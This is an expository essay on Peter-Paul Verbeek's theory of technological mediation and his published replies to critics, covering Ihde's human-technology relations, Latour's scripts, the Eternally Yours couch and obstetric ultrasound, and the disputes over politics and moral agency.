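# Peter-Paul Verbeek's "Expanding Mediation Theory" and his replies to critics

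## Mediation theory and the texts in which Verbeek answered his readers

Mediation theory is the philosophical view that the technologies people use help shape how they perceive the world and act in it, often in ways that no designer planned. Its author, Peter-Paul Verbeek (born 1970), is a Dutch philosopher who taught for many years at the University of Twente and became rector of the University of Amsterdam in October 2022. He stepped down on 31 August 2026 to become president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, according to the University of Amsterdam's *UvA rector Peter-Paul Verbeek appointed president of the KNAW* (2026).

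The older philosophers of technology whom Verbeek studied, among them Martin Heidegger and Karl Jaspers, wrote about Technology in the singular. In his view, they "reduced technology to its conditions of possibility" and then spoke as if what was true of those conditions was true of actual devices. In *Towards a Postphenomenology of Artifacts*, a review of Verbeek's first book, the American philosopher Evan Selinger (2005) grants that others had made this diagnosis before but finds that Verbeek argues it in rare detail. Hans Achterhuis, Verbeek's former teacher, used "empirical turn" for the move from studying Technology as a whole to studying particular technologies. Verbeek made that move with concepts from Don Ihde and Bruno Latour.

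### Ihde's four relations

Ihde, an American philosopher, starts from phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it. Phenomenologists use the word "intentionality" for the directedness of experience toward the world: nobody simply sees, one always sees something. Heidegger had noticed that tools have a peculiar place in this directedness. Someone driving a nail attends to the nail, and the hammer drops out of notice until its head comes loose. Ihde turned the observation into a classification of the ways a device can stand to its user. His approach, which studies human experience through case studies of particular technologies, goes by the name of postphenomenology. Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, gives an example of each relation:

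- Embodiment: a person looks through a pair of glasses at the surroundings and does not notice the glasses.
- Hermeneutic: a person reads a thermometer and has to interpret the figure, since the reading gives no sensation of heat or cold.
- Alterity: a traveller buys a train ticket from a machine and deals with it as if with another living being.
- Background: a refrigerator switches itself on and off, and forms part of the setting of experience although nobody attends to it.

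In 2006 Verbeek held that only two of the four human-technology relations, embodiment and hermeneutic, directly concern mediation. He described the device in the other two as either the end point of experience or its backdrop. He later widened the theory. In *Verbeek's theory of technological mediation*, a University of Twente course text on FutureLearn, all four relations mediate, and there are three more. In fusion, a technology such as a brain implant merges with the body. In immersion, the surroundings register people and respond to them, as when a hospital bed detects a patient's fall. In augmentation, a technology such as smart glasses adds a second field of information to the one the wearer already sees.

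A device that mediates perception also changes what a person perceives. An infrared camera hides most of what the naked eye sees in a tree but lets the viewer tell whether the tree is healthy. According to Ihde, every such device amplifies some aspects of reality and reduces others. He calls this active role "technological intentionality", a phrase that later caused trouble for Verbeek because "intentionality" in ethics usually means the capacity to form intentions.

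A device's influence is not fixed. According to Verbeek, the inventors of the telephone and the typewriter meant them for people who were hard of hearing or blind, but users made them into general means of communication and writing. Ihde uses the term multistability for the way a technology's use and meaning vary with context.

### Latour's scripts

Verbeek took concepts for action from Latour, a French philosopher and anthropologist. Latour was a leading figure in actor-network theory, which describes humans and things in the same terms, as parts of networks that act. In 1992 he and Madeleine Akrich introduced the idea that an artifact has a "script", because it can prescribe what people do much as a play's script prescribes what actors do. The script of a speed bump can be paraphrased as "slow down when you approach me". Unlike a traffic sign, which slows drivers through its meaning, the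 bump slows them because it can damage their cars. Verbeek values the concept of a script because it captures this physical kind of influence.

Verbeek (2005), in *Artifacts and Attachment*, follows Latour's analysis of the speed bump. The local authority allies itself with a piece of concrete (composition) and hands it the task of slowing traffic (delegation). The bump then slows traffic with no official present, and the effort that put it there is no longer visible (black-boxing). The driver's aim also changes, from driving slowly out of responsibility to driving slowly to save the shock absorbers. Latour calls this last step translation.

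Latour also illustrates translation with a gun. When an angry person who wants revenge has a gun at hand, the wish for revenge becomes a plan to shoot. The person is now a potential killer and the gun a potential murder weapon. Latour attributes both the action and the responsibility for it to the person and the gun together. Verbeek's later critics returned to this example.

### The synthesis in *What Things Do*

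In *What Things Do*, published in Dutch in 2000 and in English in 2005, Verbeek joined these two lines of thought. He begins from the idea that one can examine the relation between people and their world from either end. The side he calls hermeneutic, for which he draws on Ihde, concerns how the world is present to people through perception and interpretation. The existential side, for which he draws on Latour, concerns how people are present in their world through what they do and how they lead their lives. The two sides have a matching structure. Technologies amplify and reduce aspects of reality, and in a similar way they invite some actions and inhibit others.

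A car does both at once. It lets people live far from work and keep up friendships outside their neighbourhood. It also turns the landscape into a rapid series of sights without smell or sound, so a commuter who switches from the car to a bicycle relates differently to the meadows and cows along the way.

Verbeek revised both of his sources in the process. He concluded that mediation belongs to the relation between people, artifact and world, and that it can't be inferred from the artifact or the designer's plans. Latour's talk of scripts suggests instead that the influence is in the artifact, where a designer put it. Revolving doors count against this view. Their designers wanted to let people into a building and keep draughts out, and nobody intended to exclude people in wheelchairs. Yet the same door makes a building draught-free for one visitor and inaccessible to another.

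His revision of Ihde is more contentious. Ihde writes the relation as "I-technology-world", which seemed to Verbeek to presuppose a ready-made human being and a ready-made world with a device placed between them. Verbeek holds that people and their world constitute each other. What someone is, and what the world is for that person, take shape in the relation between them, and technologies help shape both. By "world" he means reality as it is present to people in concrete situations, so he is not claiming that glasses bring trees into existence. He adds that people cannot disclose just any world they like, and that their relation to the world does not determine them entirely.

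Selinger objected that Ihde had never thought otherwise. He argued that "I" and "world" in Ihde's formula only mark where a description begins, and that the description then shows how each term depends on the others. In his view, Verbeek had announced a more radical postphenomenology but had largely restated Ihde's. The objection has some force as a point about Ihde, since Verbeek hedged his reading with "seems" and "appears" and granted that Ihde's later work treats subject and object as interrelated. But it does not challenge the claim of mutual constitution, which Verbeek argued for again in 2012, against a different author.

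### The couch and the coffee cup

Verbeek's model case is a couch from Eternally Yours, a collective of Dutch industrial designers. Ecological design usually aimed to cut the pollution that a product causes in manufacture, use and disposal. Eternally Yours thought this was the wrong problem to tackle, pointing out that people discard most products long before they wear out. A product's technical life ends when it breaks beyond repair, its economic life when newer models supersede it, and its psychological life when the owner no longer likes it. The collective thought the psychological life mattered most.

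Sigrid Smits designed the upholstery with this in mind. Her velour has a stitched pattern that is invisible when the couch is new and gradually appears as people use it.

The designers inscribed in the couch a plan for its owner to keep it and go on using it. In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, Selinger puts this unwritten script into words as "Bond with me. Do not throw me away, I age gracefully." On his account, the owner sees the pattern emerge and grasps its meaning as directly as one recognises that a smile expresses happiness. He compares this with what the psychologist J. J. Gibson called an affordance, here a quality of the couch that makes further use look more attractive than disposal.

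The velour couch affects both perception and action, the two sides of Verbeek's theory. Its owner perceives wear as renewal, whereas the first scratch on polished chrome looks like damage. The couch also invites its owner to keep sitting on it and discourages throwing it out. Verbeek explains that comfort or a fashionable look would not have the same effect, because an owner who cares only about function or style can get either from another couch. A lasting bond requires attachment to this particular material object, and the velour encourages that by involving owners in its ageing.

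The effect depends on culture, because the pattern will appeal only to people whose values already incline them to welcome it. Selinger reports that Verbeek illustrates this with a thought experiment about a plastic coffee cup. The cup has the script "Throw me away" in a culture that considers plastic worthless, but could have the script "Save me" in one that prizes plastic. Elsewhere, Verbeek had given a more physical explanation, that people throw the cup away because it cannot survive repeated cleaning. The two accounts are compatible, because the material limits how often anyone can drink from the cup, while culture affects whether people treat a used cup as rubbish or as something to keep.

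Verbeek says that users of the couch are likely to become attached to it, but he gives no figures on how long buyers kept theirs. His own theory is a reason for caution, because he traces mediation to three sources and designers control only one of them. The other two are users, who interpret a product and fit it into their lives (he calls this appropriation), and the technology itself, which can have effects that nobody foresaw. He therefore advises designers to imagine how a product will influence its users or, better, to bring users, companies and pressure groups into the design process to consider this together.

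Verbeek already gives a moral argument for that advice in the 2006 article. Ethics concerns the question of how to act, and technologies that steer action give that question a material answer. In *Moralizing Technology* (2011), he extends the argument to ethical theory. He contends that technologies help shape moral decisions and actions, so moral agency, the capacity to perform actions that can be morally judged, arises from humans and technologies together and belongs to neither alone. He asks philosophers to practice what he calls accompaniment, taking part in the design and use of technologies instead of approving or rejecting them from outside.

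### The exchanges, 2009 to 2016

Two of Verbeek's texts from 2012 are easy to confuse. "Expanding Mediation Theory" is a commentary on an article by another philosopher, Yoni Van Den Eede. Verbeek's reply to critics of his views on moral agency is a different text, "The Irony of Humanism", which appeared the same year in another journal. The publication list in the University of Amsterdam's *Prof. dr. ir. P.P.C.C. (Peter-Paul) Verbeek* supplies the dates for his side of the series:

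- 2009, *Human Studies*: Andrew Feenberg, known for a critical theory of technology, reviewed *What Things Do*, and David Kaplan discussed it in "What Things Still Don't Do". Verbeek answered with "Let's Make Things Better: A Reply to My Readers".
- 2012, *Foundations of Science*: Van Den Eede had published "In Between Us", on the transparency and opacity of technological mediation, in the same journal in 2011. Verbeek (2012), in *Expanding mediation theory*, responded in five pages, welcoming the article and warning of two pitfalls in it.
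- 2012, *Philosophy and Technology*: Selinger introduced a symposium on *Moralizing Technology*. Ihde, Ibo van de Poel and Martin Peterson commented on the book, and Verbeek answered all three in "The Irony of Humanism". The journal first published the symposium with the wrong title and author group and then reissued it as an erratum, so a reader may meet it in either form.
- 2014: Verbeek returned to the dispute over moral agency in "Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology". The chapter belongs to a collection on the moral status of technical artefacts that he and Peter Kroes introduced.
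- 2016: "Toward a Theory of Technological Mediation: A Program for Postphenomenological Research", a chapter in the collection *Technoscience and Postphenomenology*, sets out an agenda for further work. Verbeek published it midway through a five-year project on the same subject, which he led from July 2014 and which the University of Twente's *Theorizing Technological Mediation (NWO-VICI)* describes as an attempt to build an "empirical-philosophical theory of technology".

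## What mediation is and whether it reaches politics

All three reviewers in the 2009 symposium on *What Things Do* found much to praise, but two thought the book had too little politics in it. Feenberg (2009), in *Review of P.-P. Verbeek, What things do*, called Verbeek's synthesis "a starting point rather than a destination" and objected that he had not come to terms with the power of technology. Kaplan (2009), in *What things still don't do*, argued more specifically that Verbeek neither analyses the material conditions in which people produce things nor criticises the social and political setting in which they design and use them. Kaplan also thought Verbeek underrated what liberal moral and political theory can contribute to judging technology. Kaplan's questions about the velour couch would be who wove the fabric, for what wages, and who can afford furniture that ages well, and Verbeek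 addresses little of this in his account of the couch.

In *From assigning to designing technological agency*, Waelbers raised the more basic question of what exactly "mediation" means and whether one can distinguish different forms of it.

In "Let's Make Things Better", Verbeek sorted the reviewers' remarks into five lines:

- how to develop a philosophical approach to technology
- how the book relates to analytic and continental philosophy
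- what its "non-modernist" metaphysics, which refuses to separate active human subjects from passive objects, is worth
- what social and political relevance the approach has
- how it relates to liberalism.

Liberalism was an awkward subject for Verbeek because he had suggested that designers deliberately shape the material environment with its mediating effects in mind. A liberal will want to know who gave designers the right to influence other people's conduct. Verbeek's advice to bring users into the design process helps with this worry, but it does not address Kaplan's complaint about production.

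### Two kinds of transparency

Yoni Van Den Eede, then a doctoral fellow in Brussels, thought that philosophers, sociologists and psychologists had each explained only certain aspects of technological mediation. He wanted to reflect on mediation "as such", and in *In Between Us* (2011) he used the concepts of transparency and opacity to do so. He looked for a theory of transparency in phenomenology, media theory, actor-network theory, postphenomenology, several strands of social science and Feenberg's critical theory of technology.

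The word "transparent" has nearly opposite meanings in phenomenology and critical theory. For a phenomenologist, a tool is transparent when its user stops noticing it, like Heidegger's hammer. For a critical theorist, a technology is transparent when people can see where it came from, whose interests it serves and what it does to society. Van Den Eede distinguished transparency of use from transparency of context, and found an "essential contradiction" between them. They might conflict because people have no reason to ask about the origins of a device that works so smoothly they don't notice it.

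A navigation app illustrates this (the example is neither Van Den Eede's nor Verbeek's). A driver who has used one for a month hardly attends to the phone. She hears the instruction to turn left and turns with her eyes on the road. The app is transparent to her in use, but becomes opaque when it loses the signal or directs her to a closed bridge. Its context is opaque to her nearly all the time. She does not know how the company ranks routes, what it does with the record of her journeys, or how many other drivers are following the same advice down the same street. A newspaper article about traffic on that street could make some of this visible to her without changing how the app feels to use.

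### Verbeek's two objections

In "Expanding Mediation Theory", Verbeek approved of Van Den Eede's step into "the realm of the social and the political", a step the 2009 reviewers had wanted Verbeek himself to take.

Verbeek objected to the phrase "in-between" for much the same reason he had objected to Ihde's formula "I-technology-world". Drawing on postphenomenology and actor-network theory, he replied that one should see mediation "as the origin of entities, not as an intermediary between them".

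He also objected that Van Den Eede discussed use and context separately, which risks hiding how they complement each other. Transparency of use is a matter of experience, while transparency of context is more a matter of knowledge. Verbeek argued that people can take responsibility for the effects of technological mediation only if they link the two. He therefore asked users and designers for a "double vision" of both at once.

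For the driver, double vision would mean following the directions while knowing that they are sending her, and several hundred other people, past a school. She can know this without thinking about it at every turn, and the knowledge may lead her to choose another route before she sets off. Verbeek's distinction between experience and knowledge therefore answers much of Van Den Eede's objection that double vision is contradictory because she would have to attend to the app and ignore it at the same moment. Double vision is still difficult in practice, because a device that works smoothly gives its users few occasions to learn about it. Even a driver with perfect double vision can take responsibility only for her own journey and cannot change how the company ranks routes, so she has much less influence than Feenberg and Kaplan were asking for.

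In *Of Humans & Cyborgs, Caterpillars & Butterflies*, Van Den Eede (2012) replied to both Verbeek and the media theorist Paul Levinson, who had also commented on the article. He explained that the two transparencies are philosophical tools, not mutually exclusive states. This is a fair defence, since an analyst may separate things that occur together, though it makes the "essential contradiction" of 2011 look more like a tension. He agreed with Levinson that technologies remediate, and mostly not for the worse, but added that people should guard against their harmful effects. He declined to take sides on whether mediation is secondary to the entities it connects, saying that his approach does not endorse this view "but does not exclude it either".

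### Can mediation come before the things it relates?

A good reason not to exclude that view is that a relation seems to need things to relate. If an unborn child came into existence only through an ultrasound scan, it would be hard to say what the technician had scanned.

Verbeek's wording varies in strength. In *Moralizing Technology* he rejected the picture of "preexisting subjects who perceive and act upon a preexisting world of objects". In *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology*, Rosenberger (2024) places that phrase beside the feminist theorist Donna Haraway's claim that "Beings do not preexist their relatings". Verbeek (2013) writes more cautiously in *Technology design as experimental ethics* that mediation "helps to constitute the reality of these entities". For example, a sonogram helps to shape what the unborn child is for its parents and what they are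 in relation to the child. Cell phones help to shape how people are "real" for each other.

The words "helps", "for" and "in relation to" are compatible with the fetus having existed before the scan. The scan changes its place in its parents' lives, since it may now be a patient and they may have a decision to make. The origin claim survives the objection if it is read this way, as a claim about what people and things are for one another and not about whether they exist. The verb "constitute" adds to the confusion because, as Smith (2015) points out in *Rewriting the constitution*, "constitution" tends toward a different sense in Ihde and Verbeek from the one it had for Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology.

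A defender of the stronger claim could answer that the parents who arrive at the clinic are products of mediation too. Earlier technologies helped to make them who they are, including the pregnancy test that gave them a reason to book the scan. However far back we look, we find only people whom technology has already shaped. This is a good argument against "pre-given" entities, if that means entities untouched by any mediation. It does not show that a particular mediation is the origin of what it relates, because someone and something were already there each time a new mediation began.

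The scanner was already there as well. A company built it, a hospital bought it, and somebody decided which women to invite for a scan. On the weaker reading of the origin claim, these facts help explain how the scan came to mediate anything, so Kaplan's question about production is also one for mediation theory.

### Power and critique from within

Verbeek gave a fuller answer on politics in *Moralizing Technology* and in two texts of 2013. He took it from the French philosopher Michel Foucault and directed it mainly at Feenberg. Feenberg holds that designers build social values into technologies as "technical codes", which afterwards look like plain engineering. One of his examples is the standard pavement without ramps, which embodied the assumption that disability was a private problem. Disability rights legislation helped to change that design.

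In *Resistance is futile*, Verbeek (2013) credits Feenberg with connecting the neo-Marxist tradition and phenomenology in a unique way. But he thinks Feenberg concentrates on a dialectical model, in which power oppresses people and they liberate themselves from it. Verbeek proposes a hermeneutic reading, drawing on Foucault's late work, in which power is the network of relations where people become subjects, rather than an external threat. Feenberg was influenced by Michel de Certeau's writing on tactics of resistance. Verbeek wants to replace those tactics with "a critical and creative accompaniment of technological developments".

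If nobody can stand outside technology, it is unclear how anyone can criticise it. In *Technology design as experimental ethics*, which reworks parts of the same article, Verbeek looks for an answer in Foucault's lecture "What is Enlightenment?" Foucault complained of a kind of blackmail, in which anyone who questions the Enlightenment is suspected of opposing reason and democracy. He recommended a "limit attitude", which means looking from within one's own situation for what is arbitrary in things that seem universal and necessary. Verbeek applies this to technology. Technologies help shape the standards by which people judge them, so a critic can get no further than the limits of the present situation. From there, the critic can still ask where a mediation comes from, what it does and whether it could be different.

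Kaplan wanted to know where technologies come from, so Verbeek's method leaves room for his question. Most of Verbeek's practical guidance, however, is about effects. Besides imagining a product's influence in advance, designers should assess it and, in some cases, build it in deliberately. He borrows a classification from the design researcher Nynke Tromp and colleagues, who sort influences by strength and visibility:

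| Influence | Strength | Visibility | Verbeek's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Strong | Explicit | A speed bump |
| Persuasive | Weak | Explicit | A beep that reminds people to wear a seat belt |
| Seductive | Weak | Hidden | A coffee machine in the hall that draws colleagues into conversation |
| Decisive | Strong | Hidden | A multi-storey building without a lift |

The classification partly meets Waelbers's request to distinguish forms of mediation. It also brings in politics, because the building without a lift, like the revolving door, excludes people in wheelchairs.

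Verbeek takes the term "accompaniment" for this practice from the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois. He distinguishes "governing" technology from "steering" it. People who govern technology accept that its development has its own dynamics and that human autonomy in relation to it is limited. He adds that people can still reject a technology, and that they can give up an outside position without giving up all critical distance.

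Verbeek is less convincing on conflict. He would keep the word "struggle" only in the sense Heidegger gave it when writing about art. In Van Gogh's painting of a pair of peasant shoes, the paint and the shoes depend on each other, and it would be strange to say that one oppresses the other. But factory owners and workers, unlike paint and shoes, have interests, and those interests can conflict.

Feenberg relied on this difference in his reply to Verbeek. He conceded that his talk of the dominating and the oppressed had been misleading, and he agreed that technologies help to form subjects. But he said he had meant a struggle between social groups with different interests in a technical system, not between humanity and technology. *Critical Constructivism*, a later statement of his position, adds the objection that capitalism is a social structure that conditions people's access to power and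 cannot be reduced to techniques or associations. A study of the links between particular people and particular devices could therefore miss it.

### The Marxist critics

Autonomist Marxists, who include the Italian philosopher Antonio Negri, give workers' struggles priority over the power of capital, which they say adapts to what workers do. Critics from this school have found Verbeek and Feenberg too much alike. Both end up recommending that users take part in design, and both treat resistance as a reaction to existing power. In one of the autonomists' examples, free software, programmers wrote licences that let anyone use and change the code. This changed the relation between producers and users, and companies later turned open-source development into a business model.

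The charge that Verbeek's approach merely reacts to technology is only partly fair, since he wants people to shape technologies while they are still being developed. The same critics argue more convincingly that a company has little reason to share design decisions unless the market or the state pushes it to. Accompaniment depends on access to the design process, and Verbeek does not explain how people should get that access from an unwilling company.

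In 2017 Verbeek replied to a neo-Marxist analysis according to which digital networks enslave a new proletariat of knowledge workers. He thought it was too abstract, because it dealt with digital technology in general and examined hardly any actual devices. He also thought it set human beings and technologies against each other. He granted that dependence on companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google was growing. But he argued that social media had also opened new political spaces, as protests in Iran, Egypt and Tunisia had shown, though there were good reasons not to overestimate their role. In his view, one could find this out only by studying technologies closely.

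His opponent replied that the proposal was to fight capitalism, not technology, using the technologies capitalism had produced, which are both poison and remedy. The opponent also thought it unrealistic to study technologies apart from the economy they operate in. This second point is strong. Close study of a navigation app can show how it changes a driver's sense of a city, but explaining why the company offers the app for free requires looking at how the company makes its money.

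### Talking and doing

Verbeek later put the contrast more bluntly, saying that critical theorists only "talk" and do not "do". "Doing" meant helping design and develop good technological solutions in the real world. Van Den Eede (2020), in *The Purpose of Theory*, asks whether a theory should "do" anything, and what that would mean. He warns that calls for doing have their own presuppositions, which can bias a theory and its use unless someone makes them explicit. He concludes that Feenberg's school may talk and postphenomenologists may do, as long as everyone is clear about what the two words mean.

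Feenberg's pavement is a reason to doubt that the two can be separated so neatly, since people had to argue for disability rights before engineers made ramps standard. Working inside a design team also has a drawback, since it helps a philosopher improve a product but makes it harder to say that nobody should make it. In 2015, Verbeek and two co-authors proposed that technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely consequences, should address ethical concerns from "within" human-technology relations. His colleagues de Boer, Hoek and Kudina question that ambition in *Can the technological mediation approach improve technology assessment?*

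Verbeek has also applied mediation theory directly to political life. In a passage from 2020 that Rosenberger quotes, he starts from an idea of politics inspired by the American philosopher John Dewey, in which publics form around issues. Verbeek adds that technologies help shape these issues, because they affect how people represent the world and so what concerns them.

Rosenberger uses the example of frog dissection in Canadian and American schools. Some states have "student choice" laws that let pupils who object do another assignment. Rosenberger treats the preserved frog as a technology that shapes the whole dispute. Because dissection is the standard, computer simulations count as mere alternatives, and their makers imitate dissection with a digital scalpel and a dead-looking frog. Pupils must either go along with dissection or become conscientious objectors. Rosenberger wants to overturn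 this entire arrangement, including the assumption that a simulation should look like a dissection.

This is a political use of mediation theory, and it ends in a demand for change. But the reasons for objecting to dissection concern the treatment of animals and the environment, and do not come from the theory. Rosenberger accepts this kind of limit. He says that postphenomenology contains no account of democracy, rights or capitalism, and that people who use it for political work often combine it with a social or political theory from elsewhere. Bas (2026), for example, draws on Hannah Arendt's conception of politics as interaction in *Technopolitical Mediation*, and considers how technologies mediate common sense.

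## Whether technologies share in moral agency

In *Moralizing Technology*, Verbeek extended mediation theory to ethics by rethinking who or what acts morally. He argues that ethical theory since the Enlightenment has treated people as active subjects and things as passive objects, and has attributed morality only to the subjects. He calls this outlook humanism, and he accepts its values but objects to its strict separation of people from things. Kroes and Verbeek (2014) explain in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* why the proposal is radical. On the traditional view, only agents and their acts can be morally good or bad, so calling a gun bad, or even morally neutral, is a category mistake.

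### Intention and freedom redefined

Philosophers usually hold that a moral agent must be able to form intentions and be free to carry them out. A pair of binoculars seems to meet neither requirement, so Verbeek revises both.

Verbeek begins with intentionality in the phenomenological sense of directedness toward the world. Someone who looks at a hillside through binoculars is directed at it in a way that neither the person nor the binoculars could bring about alone. He concludes that intentionality is "distributed" over the two, and that the technology has the nonhuman part of it. He connects this with intention in the ordinary sense through perception. People form moral intentions based on how they see a situation, so a device that shapes what they see also helps shape what they intend.

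The concept of freedom needs more revision, because hardly anyone in a technological society would be free if freedom meant the absence of outside influence. Verbeek defines it as people's ability to relate to what determines them. *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (Verbeek, 2008) takes this idea from Foucault's late work on sexual ethics in Greek and Roman antiquity. The people Foucault studied gave their passions a deliberate style rather than denying or simply obeying them. Verbeek thinks people can do the same with technologies, by finding out how a device shapes them and deciding what part it should play in their lives. He grants that this takes a mind, which artifacts lack.

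Verbeek then attributes moral agency to the human and the technology together, and illustrates this with Latour's example of a shooting. Rosen, in *The Machine and the Ghost*, quotes Verbeek's description of moral action and decision as "a joint affair between humans and technologies".

### What an ultrasound scan changes

Verbeek's main example is obstetric ultrasound, which he knew first-hand. A review in Public Discourse quotes his remark that a scan "reorganized the relations between our unborn child and ourselves".

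At the time of his 2008 article, Dutch couples could have two routine scans. The first, between the tenth and twelfth weeks, dated the pregnancy and measured the thickness of a fold at the back of the fetus's neck. Doctors used this measurement, usually together with a blood test, to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. At the second scan, at twenty weeks, they looked for defects ranging from heart conditions to a cleft lip. Couples still had time for an abortion after this scan, since Dutch law allowed it under certain conditions until the twenty-fourth week.

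The ultrasound scanner turns reflected sound into a picture that differs from what is in the womb. A fetus a few centimetres long looks as big as a newborn baby and seems to float in space, with no mother around it. Parents may learn its sex and start to use its name. Verbeek argues that all this encourages them to see the fetus as a person. The measurements also make it a possible patient, and turn a congenital disease from fate into preventable suffering. The mother loses her privileged knowledge of the fetus to medical staff, who may start to monitor her habits as a danger to it. Fathers often feel more involved.

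Above all, the scan gives parents a decision to make. It may lead them toward abortion by revealing a disease, or away from it by strengthening their attachment. The neck measurement gives only a probability of Down's syndrome. Certainty required amniocentesis, which Verbeek says caused a miscarriage in about one case in 250. This risk was often higher than the risk of Down's syndrome, so parents who wanted certainty had to accept the chance of losing a healthy child. Even a couple who wanted only a due date might end up trying to read the practitioner's face.

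In *Material morality*, a review of the book, van der Burg (2012) explains why parents cannot escape the new responsibility. Declining the scan is also a choice, so parents who refuse it are responsible for accepting the risk, and they cannot return to a time before the tests existed.

Verbeek leaves the decision with the parents. They can use the scan only to date the pregnancy, learn the risk without further testing so they can prepare for a child with health problems, have every test, or refuse them all. In the book he gives designers their own responsibility for what their products lead people to do. He does not blame the scanner, though he writes that the "amalgam" of humans and technologies bears moral responsibility.

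The case shows that a device can create a moral decision that nobody planned. The main dispute in the 2012 symposium that Selinger introduced was whether the scanner therefore shares in moral agency.

### Peterson's mountain

Peterson, then at Eindhoven University of Technology, objected that Verbeek's criterion includes too much. If things have a morally relevant intentionality because they help to shape experience, then the Matterhorn has it too, since climbers can see and do things there that they couldn't elsewhere. Peterson took Verbeek's passage about binoculars, thermometers and air conditioners, inserted the word "mountains", and argued that it applied equally well. His colleague Anthonie Meijers had suggested that artifacts differ from mountains because people make them on purpose, which gives them an "intentional history". Peterson accepted the difference but pointed out that it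 isn't part of Verbeek's criterion.

Verbeek replied in "The Irony of Humanism" that technologies help to shape people's moral intentions by mediating how people are directed at reality, but that he does not attribute moral intentions to the technologies themselves. He also criticised the idea that only human input can make an artifact morally significant. Nobody developed ultrasound to change abortion practices, so its intentional history cannot fully explain its effects. He added that people who deny ultrasound's moral role will find it harder to give it an "intentional future", in which designers anticipate such effects and redesign the device accordingly.

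Verbeek's point about ultrasound is good, but it is directed at a view Peterson did not hold. Peterson had raised intentional history as a possible defence of Verbeek and argued that it would not work. Verbeek treated it as Peterson's own theory, and did so again in 2014.

The intentional future does distinguish artifacts from mountains, since engineers can change how a scanner displays a fetus, while nobody can redesign the north face of the Matterhorn. The difference is only one of degree, because people also fix ropes to mountains and blast tunnels through them. It also concerns what people can do to a thing, so it explains why designers have duties concerning scanners, but not why a scanner would share in its users' agency when a mountain does not share in a climber's.

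Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018), in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts*, make the same objection using the example of a killing. Mary meets a man she hates and can either shoot him with a gun from her car or throw a sharp stone she finds on the ground. By Verbeek's reasoning, the stone is as much a part of the agent as the gun. Arzroomchilar and Novotný suspect he might be comfortable with this. He could accept it with little change to his position by treating hybrid agency as a claim about all the material surroundings of moral life, and technologies as the part that people can most easily change, though he did not say so in 2012.

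### One shot and two agents

Peterson's second objection concerns the shooting. Verbeek had written that agency lies in the assembly of gun and shooter, and that one can say this "without denying the importance of human responsibility in any way". Peterson thought both claims could hold only if two agents fired the gun: the person, and the person together with the gun. He asked why the gun should not then count as a third. Meijers suggested comparing the case to a bank, which can be an agent alongside its chairman. Peterson replied that the chairman and the bank are responsible for different actions, whereas Verbeek needs two agents for the same one.

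Verbeek called his position "much less complicated". He argued that once people give up the idea that only autonomous beings can be moral agents, they can acknowledge that a technology helped to shape an action and still take responsibility for that action. He returned to the point in "Some Misunderstandings", his chapter in the collection by Kroes and Verbeek. In the same collection, Christian Illies and Meijers had argued that nobody puts a murderer and his pistol in prison together. Verbeek answered that recognising the pistol's influence does not require blaming it.

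Few people would dispute this as an account of responsibility, but it does not settle who acted. If a person fired the gun and the gun influenced that person, there was one agent and one mediated action. If the person and the gun acted together as the agent, Verbeek still has to explain why only the person deserves punishment.

Peterson also attacked Verbeek's definition of freedom, comparing it with Newspeak, the official language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He thought a new sense of the word could not answer the original question, which was whether an artifact can belong to an agent that is free in the usual sense. Verbeek replied that he was building on Foucault and the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin, and that developing new concepts has always been philosophers' core business. In 2014 he specified that he meant Berlin's "positive freedom", which he described as the capability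 to act rather than the absence of constraints.

Verbeek's appeal to Foucault is fair. Berlin supports him less well, because Berlin traced positive freedom to the wish to be one's own master, which is close to the autonomy that Verbeek wants to do without. Verbeek's definition of freedom also fits poorly with hybrid agency. He calls freedom a characteristic of "human-technology associations", but by his definition it seems to belong to the people in them, since parents can examine how a scan affects them and respond to it, and the scanner can do neither.

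Verbeek left one of Peterson's objections unanswered. He had said that virtue ethics suits his approach because it is about how to live. Peterson pointed out that if the moral agent is a person together with a gun, a virtue ethicist must say that this combination has a life that can go well or badly.

### Van de Poel's leg

Van de Poel, of Delft University of Technology, was a more sympathetic critic. He accepted that mediation matters morally, largely agreed with Verbeek's practical advice, and thought the new concept of freedom showed convincingly that people can be moral agents in a technological world. He doubted only that any of this required a new concept of moral agency.

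Van de Poel found two arguments in the book, one that only ensembles of humans and technologies have agency, and another that artifacts themselves have a weaker form of it. Inferring that the parts have agency because the whole does is the fallacy of division, like inferring that Van de Poel's leg can think because he can.

Verbeek accused him in return of a "fallacy of reduction". He wrote that agency is not limited to humans, but that a thing can have a share in moral agency without being a moral agent. He agreed that things do not have moral agency and added that "neither do humans".

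Two singers in a duet produce a harmony that neither can produce alone, and each contributes to it without being a harmony (the comparison is not Verbeek's). If humans and technologies produce moral agency together in the same way, Verbeek avoids the fallacy of division, but he has to give up the suggestion that artifacts have some agency of their own.

But "neither do humans" is hard to reconcile with the book, where Verbeek denied that technologies are "fully fledged moral agents" and contrasted them in this respect with human beings. The best way to reconcile them is to say that no human being is a moral agent in isolation from things, but that human beings living among things, as everyone does, are full moral agents. Their technologies are not, even in the same relationship. Hybrid agency then means that human agency depends on technologies and takes shape through them, which van de Poel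 had no reason to deny.

Van de Poel also noticed that the book says humans and technologies "share equally in intentionality", but that technologies cannot bear responsibility. Since agency and responsibility usually go together, Verbeek needs to explain why they separate here. Verbeek replied that responsibility is one of his main reasons for taking material things seriously. Sonograms shape what parents can feel responsible for, and people who understand this can also take responsibility for how they design and use the technology.

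That explains how people's responsibility can grow, but not why only people have any. Verbeek's concept of freedom could supply the reason, since a responsible being must be able to examine the influences on it and respond to them. But this would put the most important part of moral agency back into the person. Verbeek comes close to the issue in a 2014 note, where he grants that moral agency also requires a capacity for moral reasoning. He says that this capacity, too, results from the interplay of humans and things. However, parents looking at a sonogram do the reasoning themselves, even though the image may well change how they reason.

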